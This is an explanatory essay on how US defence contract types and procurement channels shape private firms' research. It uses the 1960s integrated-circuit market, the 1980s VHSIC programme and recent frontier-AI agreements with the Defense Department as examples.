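# Defence technology contracts and the direction of private research

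## How defence contracts pay technology firms and reach their research

Defence technology contracts are agreements under which armed forces buy equipment, software and research from private firms. One buyer is the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025. Its website's list of new contracts for one day in June 2025 included aircraft windshield panels and a prototype agreement with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

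Many firms that sell to the military also do private research, meaning research and development that a firm chooses and pays for itself. People asked whether military money changes that research in the 1960s, when the concern was integrated circuits, and they are asking again about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A contract can change the rate of a firm's research (how much it does) or its direction (which problems and designs it chooses). If a contract only lets a firm hire fifty more engineers for work it had already planned, the rate goes up but the direction doesn't change.

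### The contract forms

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets how agencies may buy and which kinds of contract they may sign. The council in charge of the regulation is overhauling it, and issued interim model text in 2025 and opened formal rulemaking in June 2026, according to a law-firm alert, *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The current text on contract types, *FAR Overhaul*, mainly divides contracts into fixed-price and cost-reimbursement.

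Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs. A firm that agrees to build a radio for $10 million keeps $2 million if it spends $8 million, and loses $2 million if it spends $12 million. Fixed price is the default, and with some exceptions officials must use it when they buy a commercial product.

A cost-reimbursement contract pays the firm's allowable costs up to a ceiling. The cost-plus-fixed-fee version adds a fee that stays the same when costs rise. If the $10 million radio ends up costing $12 million, and officials agree to exceed the original estimate, the firm recovers the $12 million and earns the same fee. Officials may use cost-reimbursement contracts only when they cannot define the requirement, or estimate its cost, well enough to fix a price, which is usually the case in research. They may not use them for commercial products, and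 they may not set the fee as a percentage of cost, because that would reward a firm for spending more.

The choice between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts determines who pays when an idea fails. A firm on a fixed price has good reason to stick to designs it knows. On cost-plus it can afford to try something that may not work, though its profit on the contract is limited. *Fixed Price, First Choice* (Fuentes, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of 30 April 2026 that pushed agencies further towards fixed prices. At the Defense Department, the head of the agency or a senior delegate must now approve a written justification for most contracts worth $100 million or more that are not fixed-price. The rule exempts research and development contracts, so it mainly affects purchases.

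Research contracts vary in how tightly they bind the firm. Some require a definite end product, such as a report on whether a new alloy survives a given temperature. Others require only a certain amount of work on a broadly described problem, and the government pays even if the researchers find nothing useful. Under a cost-sharing contract, the government covers only part of the cost and pays no fee, so a firm would normally sign one only if it expected to use the results elsewhere.

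The Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer programmes reserve part of federal agencies' outside research budgets for small companies. The Defense Department makes at least 2,250 such awards a year, worth nearly $3 billion in fiscal 2023, or about half of the federal total, according to CSIS's *SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation*. The programmes lapsed in the autumn of 2025, which froze billions of dollars, and Congress renewed them in April 2026, through 2031 (University of Washington, *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law*, 2026). The new law adds awards of up to $30 million for firms that have already won a second-stage award and can match the money dollar for dollar with private capital or other federal funds, as the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After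 Six-Month Lapse* explains.

Established contractors can also recover the cost of research that they choose themselves and the government did not order. They add the cost of this independent research and development to the overhead they charge on their other contracts, if the work is of potential interest to the Defense Department. In *Defense Science and Technology* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, put the reimbursements at about $4 billion to $5 billion a year. It also found that the Department did not know how the projects fitted its own technology goals. Part of the reason was a 2014 policy change that, according to Federal News Network, reduced the Department's oversight of this research.

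Reimbursement pays firms to do more research but leaves most of the choice of subject to them. GAO found that contractors had put only 40 per cent of their independent research dollars into the Department's stated priorities, Military & Aerospace Electronics (2020) reported. The Lexington Institute's *Five Ways GAO Fails To Understand Defense Industry Independent R&D* objects that the priorities did not exist when the projects began, that GAO left out secret research, and that the whole purpose of the scheme is to give firms freedom. The timing objection has force, since officials set out the priorities in 2018 and GAO's figure covers several years of spending, but the last one supports the view that the scheme leaves this choice to firms by design.

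The remaining form is the other transaction agreement, a contract outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation for research, prototypes or follow-on production. The Defense Department used it for its 2025 agreements with frontier AI companies. The two sides negotiate all the terms from scratch, including those on intellectual property and accounting. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) shows that Defense Department money in these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. They appeal to firms that find ordinary defence contracting slow and intrusive, but they give the department less information about contractors' costs. Partly for that reason, ten of the eighteen weapons programmes that GAO examined planned to return to standard contracts for production.

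The law on prototypes is the U.S. Code section *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. Its definition of a prototype is wide enough to take in a pilot of existing commercial technology. To use the authority, officials must meet one of four conditions:

- a "nontraditional" defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part in the project;
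- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- at least a third of the cost comes from outside the federal government;
- a senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

Nontraditional does not mean small or new. GAO's tables count Microsoft as one.

The form is valuable to a firm because the Department may award it the production work without a new competition, if the Department chose the prototype's participants competitively and they completed it successfully. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for officials, adds the condition that the original agreement must have provided for the production work. An amendment of December 2024 also permits separate follow-on awards, so that condition now seems weaker than the guide suggests. Production awards above $100 million still require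 notice to Congress and a written finding that the authority is essential to critical national security objectives.

So a small prototype can lead to a large order. In fiscal 2024 the Department committed over $16 billion to prototypes and $2 billion to production through other transaction agreements, but it does not track the standard production contracts that grew out of prototypes. GAO concluded that the Department cannot say how often prototypes lead to production, and firms deciding whether to bid presumably cannot tell either.

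### Why a ceiling is not revenue

News reports usually give a contract's ceiling, the most it may pay, rather than its obligations, the money the government has committed so far. The difference can be very large and is often deliberate. In an indefinite-quantity contract, for example, the government must order a stated minimum and may order up to a stated maximum, which the firm must be ready to deliver.

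The gap between a contract's ceiling and the money obligated is widest in OpenAI's agreement of June 2025. OpenAI described a "$200 million ceiling", but the Defense Department obligated $1,999,998 at signing. A copy of the procurement record at HigherGov, a commercial database, still showed $2.0 million obligated at the end of March 2026, and the end date had moved to June 2027. The record undercuts the contrast that Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) drew between this deal, then due to finish in about a year, and other big technology contracts, which spread their headline values over many years and guarantee little of them. The full $200 million would have been 2 per cent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time, and the sum obligated was 0.02 per cent.

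OpenAI's agreement to provide AI training to US Cyber Command had a ceiling of only $3.5 million, but the government committed all of it, according to a HigherGov record. That was more than it committed under the "$200 million" agreement. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, points out that other transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the public website for federal spending, which helps explain why press accounts rely on ceilings. Ceilings can be a poor guide to spending on much larger deals too. The Army gave Microsoft a production agreement for headsets with a ceiling of $21.9 billion and later scaled it back. GAO counted $1.7 billion in obligations to Microsoft under all its other transaction agreements with the Department from fiscal 2021 to 2024.

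Obligated money is revenue, and a firm spends most of it on doing the work. When choosing projects, the firm considers the margin left over and whatever it expects the contract to lead to.

### The channels of influence

Orders are the simplest way for a military buyer to influence a firm's research. A firm that expects the military to buy ten thousand units of a product will spend its own money learning to make it, even without a research contract. Because the firm is investing in expected sales, the right to follow-on production can matter more to it than the sum in the prototype agreement. This reliance on expected sales also makes the influence fragile, since other suppliers will put less trust in the next promise if officials cancel one large order.

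Research funding lowers a firm's costs, which can make a project worth doing that the firm would otherwise have judged too risky or too far from a product. But officials can rarely tell which projects those are, and a firm has a strong incentive to propose work it already planned to do.

Technical specifications define what the product must do, and they can determine much of its design. The current rules suggest incentive payments for a missile's range, an aircraft's speed or an engine's thrust, partly to "motivate contractor efforts that might not otherwise be emphasized". This is about as explicit as procurement rules get about steering contractors' work. Buyers can steer design this way only when they ask for something new. When they buy a commercial product off the shelf, the firm has already written most of the specification. The seller of an AI model may even impose usage restrictions,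 which limit what customers may do with the model. OpenAI, for example, said that every use under its 2025 agreement had to comply with its usage policies.

Data and briefings can influence a firm's research without any order from the government. A firm may learn which problems the military would pay to solve, or get access to records that no commercial customer holds. Information also flows to the government. The Washington Times reported that OpenAI's programme for public agencies offers them custom models and insight into the company's future plans. An official who sees a plan early can object to it or ask for additions while changes are still easy to make. The firm is free to ignore him, but it is nearly impossible to tell from outside whether firms do, and this is probably the channel with the thinnest public record.

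Classified projects require staff with government security clearance, working in approved rooms and on approved networks. A firm that has already paid for these is better placed to win the next classified contract, and the Department has fewer suppliers to choose from. This tends to make it harder for either side to end the relationship. Cleared engineers also cannot freely share what they learn with uncleared colleagues, so classified research is less likely to change the firm's commercial products.

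The government can pressure a firm by threatening to exclude it from defence work. It can decline to renew a contract, bar the firm from new ones, or designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government shut a supplier out of its contracts and out of its contractors' work on them. The Trump administration designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026. A firm can stand to lose much more than any contract on offer is worth, because exclusion puts its existing sales at risk, including sales to private companies that do defence work.

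### What would count as changing direction

A defence contract shapes the direction of private research when the firm does research that it would not otherwise have done and its commercial work changes too. New research alone is not enough. A firm paid to harden a radio against radiation does some new research, but if it keeps the job in a separate building and goes on designing the same consumer radios, the buyer has bought a service without changing the firm's own research. A change in commercial work does not by itself show that the contract had an effect, since firms often change their commercial plans for reasons unrelated to the military.

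It is difficult to show that a firm did research it "would not otherwise have done", because nobody can observe the same firm over the same years without the contract. The usual substitutes are the firm's research plans from before the contract, or a comparison with similar firms that narrowly failed to win one. Staff moves are good evidence, particularly when senior people leave a commercial project. A commercial product with a design feature first written for a military specification is also good evidence, and it is stronger evidence if the firm keeps the feature after the military funding ends.

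Sales and jobs figures are much weaker evidence, though officials like to quote them. In the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Reauthorizations accelerate tech for War Department*, Kelly Loeffler, head of the Small Business Administration, credits the Department's small-business awards with a return of 22 to one and about $121 billion in revenues. Those figures may be right, but revenue after an award cannot show what the firms would have worked on without it.

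Economists also study how public money changes the amount firms spend on research. It crowds in private research when it leads firms to spend more of their own money, and crowds it out when it replaces spending they would have made anyway. Suppose a firm spends $50 million a year on its own research and then wins a $10 million research contract. If its own spending rises to $54 million, the contract has crowded in $4 million. If its own spending falls to $43 million, the contract has crowded out $7 million, and total research has grown by only $3 million. Economists have tried to measure which effect prevails across many firms, but these estimates don't show whether the direction of research has changed, because a firm could keep its total spending level while replacing all its own projects with the military's.

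### A worked example

Suppose a firm has a research team on project A, a commercial product, and the Defense Department offers it a contract for project B. The firm will move the team if

*M* + *L* + *V*(B) > *V*(A)

where *M* is the margin on the contract, *L* is the profit the firm expects from later orders (the chance of getting them times what they would earn), and *V*(A) and *V*(B) are the commercial values of the two projects, meaning the profit each would bring from civilian customers. All the amounts are in today's money and after the cost of the work. The numbers below are invented.

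| $ million | Small firm, only team | Large firm, main research team | Large firm, newly hired team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract margin | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected profit from later orders | 3 (25% chance of 12) | 30 (10% chance of 300) | 30 (10% chance of 300) |
| Commercial value of B | 1.5 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total for B** | **5** | **60** | **60** |
| Value of the alternative | 4 | 400 | 15 |
| Decision | Moves to B | Stays on A | Takes on B |

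A contract margin of half a million dollars is enough to move the small firm to project B. Because the firm has only one team, its whole research programme moves and project A stops. Whatever it later sells to civilians will come out of B, so both parts of the definition are met.

Most of B's value lies in the later orders. The firm breaks even when the chance of winning them is one in six. At 15 per cent, the total for B drops to $3.8 million and the team stays where it is. The small firm's decision therefore depends on a probability that, as GAO found, the Department does not have the records to estimate. A founder who treats the contract's ceiling as a sales forecast will badly overestimate B's value.

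The large firm's offer is twenty times bigger in margin and twelve times bigger in total, but the main team still does not move. Moving it would take a far larger offer. With the other figures unchanged, the expected profit from later orders would have to exceed $370 million. At a 10 per cent chance of winning those orders, they would have to earn more than $3.7 billion in profit.

Yet the large firm still signs, because it can hire a new team without taking anyone off project A. The right comparison for that team is with the next-best use of the same money and management time, which is worth $15 million here, and B is worth much more. The firm gains a defence unit and does more research than before, including some it would not otherwise have done, while its main programme continues unchanged. An observer who saw only the contract and the new unit could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the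 military had redirected the company.

This result depends on whether the firm can buy more of what it needs. Some things are scarce even for a rich company, such as its best researchers or, in AI, computing capacity. If B used enough of these to delay A by a few months, at a cost of $50 million, B's total cost would be $65 million and the firm would turn the contract down. Scarcity therefore protects A unless the military offers enough to outbid the firm's own customers.

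A side project can also change a firm's commercial work if the defence unit develops a technique that is useful in the main product. The inequality does not account for this effect. It is most likely with dual-use technology, which has both military and commercial buyers, and least likely where security clearance rules separate the defence unit from the rest of the firm.

The threat of exclusion can also give a firm reason to change its main product. Suppose refusing a government demand would cost the large firm $350 million of the value of A, because customers with defence contracts would have to drop its product. If a side team can satisfy the demand, the firm will set one up and leave A alone. But if the government wants the main product itself changed, a side team is not enough, and the firm has reason to accept any change that costs it less than $350 million, which is nearly six times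 the reward the contract could offer.

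## The military as first buyer of integrated circuits, 1958–1970

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a complete electronic circuit in a single piece of semiconductor. The private firms Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor developed the first ones in 1958 and 1959. In 1962 the US government bought nearly everything the industry shipped. No other case better supports the view that armed forces can steer private research simply by placing orders. Employ America's *A Brief History of Semiconductors* (2022) restates that view for present-day policy, arguing that the government guided early chip production with supply incentives, demand support and regulatory coordination.

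In the same years the armed services also paid firms directly for research on smaller circuits, and most of those designs came to nothing. Historians can therefore use this period to compare buying products with funding designs.

### The designs that the services funded

Military electronics in the early 1950s ran on vacuum tubes, which were bulky and fragile. A 1952 study found that tubes kept 60 per cent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper that draws heavily on the economist Richard Levin. Transistors were smaller and more reliable, but a large system needed thousands of them, and many failures happened in the wiring between parts.

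Each service paid for its own solution. The Navy had already spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, which automated the assembly of small circuits. The method worked, but new ways of producing transistors had made it obsolete by the time the project ended in 1953.

The Army backed micro-modules, small blocks made by shrinking ordinary components and stacking them. The blocks could go into almost any equipment. When the first $5 million contract went to the electronics company RCA, Radio & TV News' *Micro-Modules* (1958) listed possible uses from portable radios to satellite instruments. The Army spent $26 million on the programme between 1957 and 1963, mostly at RCA. But a micro-module still consisted of separate parts that manufacturers had to make, test and join.

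The Air Force chose a more radical idea, molecular electronics, and Westinghouse became its main developer. Engineers would arrange a material so that the whole piece performed a function, such as amplifying a signal, rather than shrink a conventional circuit. No part of the piece would correspond to a particular transistor or resistor. Electronics World's *Molecular Electronics* (1960) reported plans for a complete radio receiver of this kind in perhaps a year. Westinghouse demonstrated a phonograph with a preamplifier the size of a match head. The weakness of the approach seems to have been that engineers could not reuse familiar circuit designs and had to find a new arrangement of material for each function.

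Jack Kilby, who joined Texas Instruments in 1958, was due to work on the company's own micro-module project. He thought the Army's system was needlessly complicated, according to ChipsEtc's *The RCA Micro-Module*, and wondered whether he could make all the components from one piece of material. He demonstrated a working circuit that August and put a whole circuit on one bar of germanium in September. Kilby's circuit kept the familiar components, so engineers could still use their existing designs, but it removed much of the assembly.

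Kilby built his devices by hand, but Fairchild could manufacture them with the planar process, which its engineer Jean Hoerni had invented for transistors. Workers grow a layer of oxide on a silicon wafer, open holes in it by a photographic method, and let other elements diffuse through the holes to form the components. They then lay metal over the oxide to connect the components. These steps produce many circuits at once. Robert Noyce, one of Fairchild's founders, filed a patent for a planar integrated circuit in July 1959.

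Kilby had no government funding, which was not unusual. A 1977 MIT study quoted by Slomovic concluded that substantially none of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defence-sponsored projects. That was a poor return on the services' research budgets, though some of the work they funded came close to what eventually succeeded. The Air Force, for example, had paid RCA to make integrated logic gates, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Integrated Circuit*.

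Government research money also helped the firms after they had made their inventions. The Air Force continued its molecular electronics programme but gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to design and make silicon circuits. In 1961 the company built a demonstration computer in which 587 of its circuits replaced 8,500 conventional components. The company's brochure, *A Microminiature Computer*, gives the weight as 10 ounces and describes the machine as part of the molecular electronics programme. Officials had used a budget for one technology to support a rival technology, which a stricter research plan might have prevented.

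### The Minuteman II and Apollo orders

Most private customers did not want the new circuits, which were slow and cost many times as much as the few transistors they replaced. IBM, which in 1960 was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided against them for its new System/360 computers. Designers of missiles and spacecraft were more willing to pay because they had to save weight and power.

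The MIT laboratory that designed the Apollo guidance computer for NASA began with small purchases. In April 1962 it ordered 200 logic circuits from Fairchild at $29.10 each, and five weeks later another 1,000, EEJournal reports. Fairchild delivered from stock within days, while Texas Instruments was charging $1,000 each for 64 hand-built devices and had not yet shipped them. That December the laboratory's Eldon Hall recommended using integrated circuits in the computer. He chose a single type, a three-input gate, so that engineers had to prove only one component reliable, and Philco took on volume production, according to All About Circuits' *One Giant Leap for Engineering Kind*.

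The guidance computer for the Air Force's Minuteman II nuclear missile needed circuits that nobody yet sold. In the autumn of 1962, Texas Instruments won a contract to develop and produce them. The Computer History Museum counts 13 custom designs on one page and 22 on another. *Minuteman integrated circuits* (Platzek and Kilby, 1964) describes how engineers from the missile contractor and Texas Instruments worked out the designs together.

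MIT chose from a range that Fairchild had already developed, whereas the Minuteman contractor helped decide what Texas Instruments would make and so had more influence over design. A product order can also pay for a good deal of design work, so buying products and funding their development can overlap.

Popular histories probably give Apollo too much credit as an early buyer of integrated circuits. According to a NASA page, MIT had used about 60 per cent of the world's available integrated circuits by 1963. That may be true of the number of circuits at an early date, but it cannot be true of spending over the whole period. The Computer History Museum's *1962* puts Apollo's consumption at 200,000 circuits costing $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total. The government bought $111 million worth of the circuits from 1962 to 1965, so Apollo accounted for at most about a twentieth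 of that. Minuteman had become the largest single user by 1965.

The annual figures below come from a 1971 study by the economist John Tilton, which Slomovic reproduces. "Government" includes NASA and several civilian and intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, so the military share was somewhat lower. Tilton estimated the government figures for 1962 to 1964. The column for other buyers is the difference between the first two columns.

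| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Government ($ million) | Other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Government purchases rose every year, but the government's share of the total fell because other customers' purchases rose much faster, from $6 million in 1964 to $197 million in 1968.

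Prices fell steeply over the same period. According to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965), many circuits cost more than $100 at first, but by late 1965 an industrial customer could buy a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, for a dollar. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) gives the journalist Fred Kaplan's figures of $32 a chip in 1961 and $1.25 in 1971. These prices are for different circuits made to different standards, so they show only roughly how fast prices fell.

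### How orders lowered costs

Chip makers lower their costs largely by learning to spoil fewer chips. Slomovic reproduces typical figures from the 1970s, in which 8.9 per cent of a new product's circuits survive every stage of manufacture, compared with 25.9 per cent for a mature product. If a wafer costs the same to process in both cases, wafer processing costs about a third as much per working circuit for the mature product.

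Economists summarise this kind of improvement in a learning curve. For one type of memory chip in the 1970s, each doubling of cumulative output cut the price to 68 per cent of its previous level. After *n* doublings, the price is

*P* = *P*₀ × 0.68ⁿ

where *P*₀ is the starting price. At that rate a $30 circuit would reach $1 after about nine doublings, when total output had grown roughly 450 times. The rate for the circuits of the 1960s may have been different, but any such curve creates the same difficulty. Every customer would like to buy after the price has fallen, and somebody has to buy before. IBM could afford to wait. The Air Force and NASA had deadlines and valued low weight enough to pay the early prices, and the government's progress payments gave suppliers cash while they learned.

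Reliability testing made each military part more expensive. Much of the electronics in Minuteman missiles had to run continuously for years while the missiles stood ready in underground silos. Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* describes how Autonetics, the guidance contractor, planned to station specialists in each component maker's plant. Autonetics gave every part a serial number and kept a record of its manufacture. A supplier could then trace a failure to a production step and correct it, which also helped later customers.

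The Minuteman programme seems to have influenced research as well as production. A guide from the Computer History Museum (2017) links Hoerni's invention of the planar process to a potential reliability problem in the first Minuteman's guidance computer. The oxide layer in his process protects the sensitive parts of a transistor from contamination. If the museum is right, a military customer's problem led a private firm to a technique that it then used in its commercial products and that the whole industry kept using. That would be very strong evidence that military demand changed the direction of private research, although the case concerns transistors and predates any order for integrated circuits.

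The government also liked to have a second source, another company able to make the same part. The original designer had to share know-how with a competitor, but customers were more willing to adopt a new part if one factory's failure could not cut off the supply. Small firms with new products often welcomed the arrangement for that reason, and some earned money as second sources while they built up their own markets. Second sourcing also increased competition. By May 1964, Electronics (1964) was asking whether a price war had broken out in integrated circuits, so learning did not account for all of the fall in prices.

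### Fairchild's preference for products

Fairchild did best when it could sell one design to many customers. Research contracts suited that business less well, because they tied engineers to one customer's problem and could bring secrecy rules. In 1948 Bell Laboratories, where the transistor was invented, feared that the military would classify the device, and told officials about it only a week before the public announcement. It could wait that long because it had used no government money. Fairchild had similar reasons to keep its research independent, even while it sold heavily to missile and space programmes.

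In the early 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cut budgets and opened more contracts to competition. *From tubes to chips*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that Christophe Lécuyer's history of Silicon Valley argues that this pushed firms there towards civilian markets. Varian Associates moved into medical and scientific instruments, among other products. Fairchild worked on mass-production methods to cut the cost of its silicon transistors and promoted them for new commercial uses. On this account, the Defense Department changed the direction of private research partly by becoming a less generous customer. The review adds that Fairchild was nonetheless slow to profit commercially from the integrated circuit.

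Westinghouse received research money from the Air Force and later supplied circuits for Minuteman II. In 1964, it and Motorola together held close to 20 per cent of the market. Yet Elektronik (1970) reported that Westinghouse never made a profit on integrated circuits and stopped producing them. Military research money and orders did not give the company a business that could survive in the civilian market.

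### Whether the same chips would have come later

Computer makers, like missile designers, had to contend with thousands of parts and connections that could fail, so some civilian demand would have existed without the military. A start-up, Scientific Data Systems, shipped the first commercial computer with integrated circuits in 1964, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, and a hearing-aid amplifier went on sale the same year. The transistor shows that private demand could be enough. Slomovic notes that the Bell telephone system was a large enough customer to justify the research, and that several historians found no evidence that military demand played a significant part in the invention.

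The civilian products of 1964 appeared after the government had been buying integrated circuits for two years and prices had dropped. IBM did not ship a computer with integrated circuits until 1969. Without the orders for Minuteman and Apollo, some other customer would have had to pay the early prices, and IBM, the obvious candidate, had already declined. Those orders probably made cheap chips available several years earlier, though nobody can say exactly how many.

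It is harder to show that the military chose the technology. The services wanted small, light and reliable circuits and ran several research programmes at once to get them, but the firms found the method, which those programmes had not been set up to develop. Texas Instruments still had the military in mind when, after Kilby's demonstration, it began dropping its other miniature products to concentrate on the integrated circuit. The prospect of sales must have counted for much more in that decision than research funding. The Air Force's contract was worth $1.15 million, while the government bought $402 million of integrated circuits from all suppliers between 1962 and 1968.

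Silicon is better evidence that military demand changed the direction of research. In 1954 a silicon transistor cost $23.95 and a germanium one $3.56. The military bought silicon anyway because it needed devices that worked over a wider range of temperatures, which gave firms a reason to learn to purify and process a difficult material. The planar process depends on the oxide that silicon forms. Kilby's first circuits were germanium, but the Air Force's contract with Texas Instruments called for silicon. Chip makers might well have switched to silicon eventually because of its oxide, but they could switch quickly in the 1960s because military customers had already paid for a decade of experience with it.

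The government had this much influence while it was almost the only customer. By 1968 other customers were buying nearly two-thirds of the output, and they had less need for parts that could withstand extreme temperatures or stay in production for the lifetime of a missile. At the end of the 1970s, the Defense Department had to start a research programme to get advanced chips for its own needs.

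## The military as a small customer: the VHSIC programme and SEMATECH, 1980–1996

In the early 1960s the government bought nearly every chip the industry shipped. The Defense Department's chip purchases grew substantially in the 1970s, but commercial sales grew much faster and made up more than 90 per cent of the market by 1978, according to the VHSIC Program Office's final report, *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990). The Department responded with the VHSIC research programme. Leonard Weisberg, who designed the programme, put the military share at 7 per cent.

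Chip makers concentrated on memory chips and microprocessors for civilian customers. Most military versions went through separate approval on low-volume production lines after the commercial versions were on sale. By 1980 the chips in many weapons were ten years or more behind those in commercial products. The military could not close the gap by buying commercial chips, because most could not withstand the temperatures and radiation that weapons had to survive.

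The Department tried two remedies. From 1980 it paid firms to develop chips the military needed, and from 1987 it paid about half the cost of manufacturing research the firms wanted for themselves.

### What the VHSIC programme asked for

The Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme, or VHSIC, ran from March 1980 to September 1990 and cost about $918 million. It was the decade's largest government-funded semiconductor research effort, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). It aimed to give weapon designers chips as advanced as any sold commercially, and as early as commercial buyers got them.

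The Department set targets for the smallest feature on a chip, first 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and then 0.5 microns. It also set a minimum for a measure of processing power:

functional throughput rate = (number of logic gates × clock speed) ÷ chip area

The first generation of VHSIC chips had to reach 5 × 10¹¹ gate-hertz per square centimetre, which required 20,000 gates per square centimetre at the minimum clock speed of 25 megahertz. The second generation had to reach 10¹³ at 100 megahertz, which required 100,000 gates per square centimetre. First-generation chips also had to work from −55°C to 85°C, and both generations had to survive radiation and include circuits that tested them for faults.

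Commercial firms were already working towards smaller features and higher speeds. The VHSIC programme office expected its size targets to fall within the leading firms' existing development plans, and hoped to get the results sooner. The programme also had goals that most chip makers did not share, such as radiation resistance, which few commercial customers needed.

| Phase | Start | Work | Main contractors |
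|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 1980 | Planning studies | General Electric, Honeywell, Hughes, IBM, Raytheon, Rockwell, Texas Instruments, TRW, Westinghouse |
| 1 | May 1981 | 1.25-micron chips | Honeywell, Hughes, IBM, Texas Instruments, TRW, Westinghouse |
| 2 | November 1984 | 0.5-micron chips | Honeywell, IBM, TRW |
| 3 | 1980, alongside the others | Smaller contracts on production equipment, packaging and design tools | About 50 organisations at first |

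The original estimate for the VHSIC programme was $339 million. By the time of a critical audit by GAO (1985), it had risen to $781 million, mostly because the Department had begun to worry in 1982 that nobody would buy the chips. It feared that contractors would let their production lines run down for lack of orders, and that weapon developers would avoid an unproven part. It therefore added $192 million to improve manufacturing and $148 million to help weapon developers build prototypes around VHSIC chips. The Department had to subsidise both the suppliers and its own weapons programmes because it could not offer orders on the scale of the 1960s.

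The manufacturing subsidies may have achieved less than their cost suggests. A VHSIC chip initially cost about $5,000, and the Department projected that the subsidies would reduce this to $500 by 1987. But it also projected that the cost would fall to $1,500 without them, as contractors improved their methods. By these projections, $3,500 of the $4,500 saving per chip would have come without the subsidies.

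By December 1984 the contractors had produced only about half of the 29 planned chip types, and only one of them had met the May 1984 deadline for demonstrating its chips in a working subsystem. The Department had cut back other tasks, including early research on the second generation, to stay within the contract prices.

### Why some chip makers kept their distance

Most of the main contractors were defence electronics companies or computer makers, which made chips largely for their own systems. Texas Instruments was the main exception. Motorola and National Semiconductor, which sold chips to any buyer, worked as subcontractors. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices led none of the main chip contracts. In 1987 William Perry, a former head of Pentagon research, said he was disappointed that VHSIC had only partly brought the independent chip makers and the defence contractors together.

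Honeywell's experience suggests why a commercial firm might hesitate. Its managers recognised that a VHSIC contract would mean working under Defense Department restrictions and losing some proprietary advantage. Contractors also had to plan for a second supplier and for selling their chips to other defence companies. Honeywell accepted these terms because the work would strengthen its military business. A firm that mainly sold memory chips to computer makers would have had to accept similar terms for better access to 7 per cent of the market, and to take engineers off products for the other 93 per cent.

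GAO found over a dozen defence contractors and chip suppliers outside the programme spending their own money to develop similar manufacturing. Raytheon and Harris signed unpaid contracts to exchange information with the government. These firms wanted future military orders, and they knew from the programme which technology to prepare.

Export controls gave commercial firms another reason for caution. When Congress first funded VHSIC, it called for the State Department's arms-export rules to govern the technology until it was no longer state of the art. Those rules had previously covered only chips designed specifically for military use, while the Commerce Department licensed exports of all general-purpose chips, including those built to military specifications. A firm with civilian customers abroad therefore had good reason to keep its main products separate from the programme.

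In 1984 the Defense Department's policy officials proposed to classify the entire VHSIC programme. Its research officials objected that this would raise costs and create serious problems for the firms. The Secretary of Defense sided with the policy officials, who gave way only after senior industry figures intervened. A compromise in 1986 placed controls on unclassified VHSIC information much like those on classified information, but officials wrote few contracts that complied with it.

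The lobbying shows that participants took the controls seriously. It is less certain that the controls affected firms' original decisions to join, because the Department briefed participants on the arms-export rules in February 1981, when the planning studies were already complete, and the fight over classification came three years later. The small size of the military market probably kept more firms away than the controls did.

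### What reached weapons and commercial products

The contractors eventually demonstrated all 29 first-generation chips and nine second-generation ones, but getting them into weapons took much longer. In its final report, the VHSIC Program Office gave two main examples of systems ready for production, an airborne computer due in 1990 and a radar processor for the F-16 fighter due in 1991. In the computer, five VHSIC chips replaced thirteen older ones, and the total chip cost of the development work fell from $2.55 million to $650,000. These gains were substantial but came a decade after the programme began. Larry Sumney, its first director, blamed the delay on the ten-year development cycle of weapons and conceded that some of the chips had found no use.

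The most widely used result was the VHSIC Hardware Description Language, or VHDL, a computer language for describing a chip's structure and behaviour in a standard form. In 1980 a 20,000-gate chip could cost more than $2 million and take two years to design. With VHDL, engineers could simulate a chip before making it, generate tests for it, and pass its description to a second manufacturer. The Defense Department wanted the language partly so that it could replace parts after their makers had stopped producing them. Commercial designers also had trouble designing complex chips, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers adopted VHDL as an industry standard.

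The Department had earlier planned a complete set of chip-design software, but dropped it because commercial companies were moving too fast to match. It instead supported a common language, VHDL, and required documentation in it for new custom chips in military systems. A buyer with a small market share could do this cheaply, since a standard becomes more useful to each firm as others adopt it.

VHSIC seems to have changed the timing of chip research more than its direction. Weisberg estimated that advanced military chips arrived three to five years earlier than they otherwise would have, and that contractors invested at least twice as much as the government paid them. Honeywell alone put in about $300 million, nearly three times its contract funding, and brought forward a design-software project in one of its computer divisions by almost two years. Weisberg had designed the programme and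 was by then a Honeywell vice-president, so his figures are probably somewhat generous. Even by his account, Honeywell's new business was in radiation-resistant chips for military and space customers, and its commercial work sped up without changing direction much.

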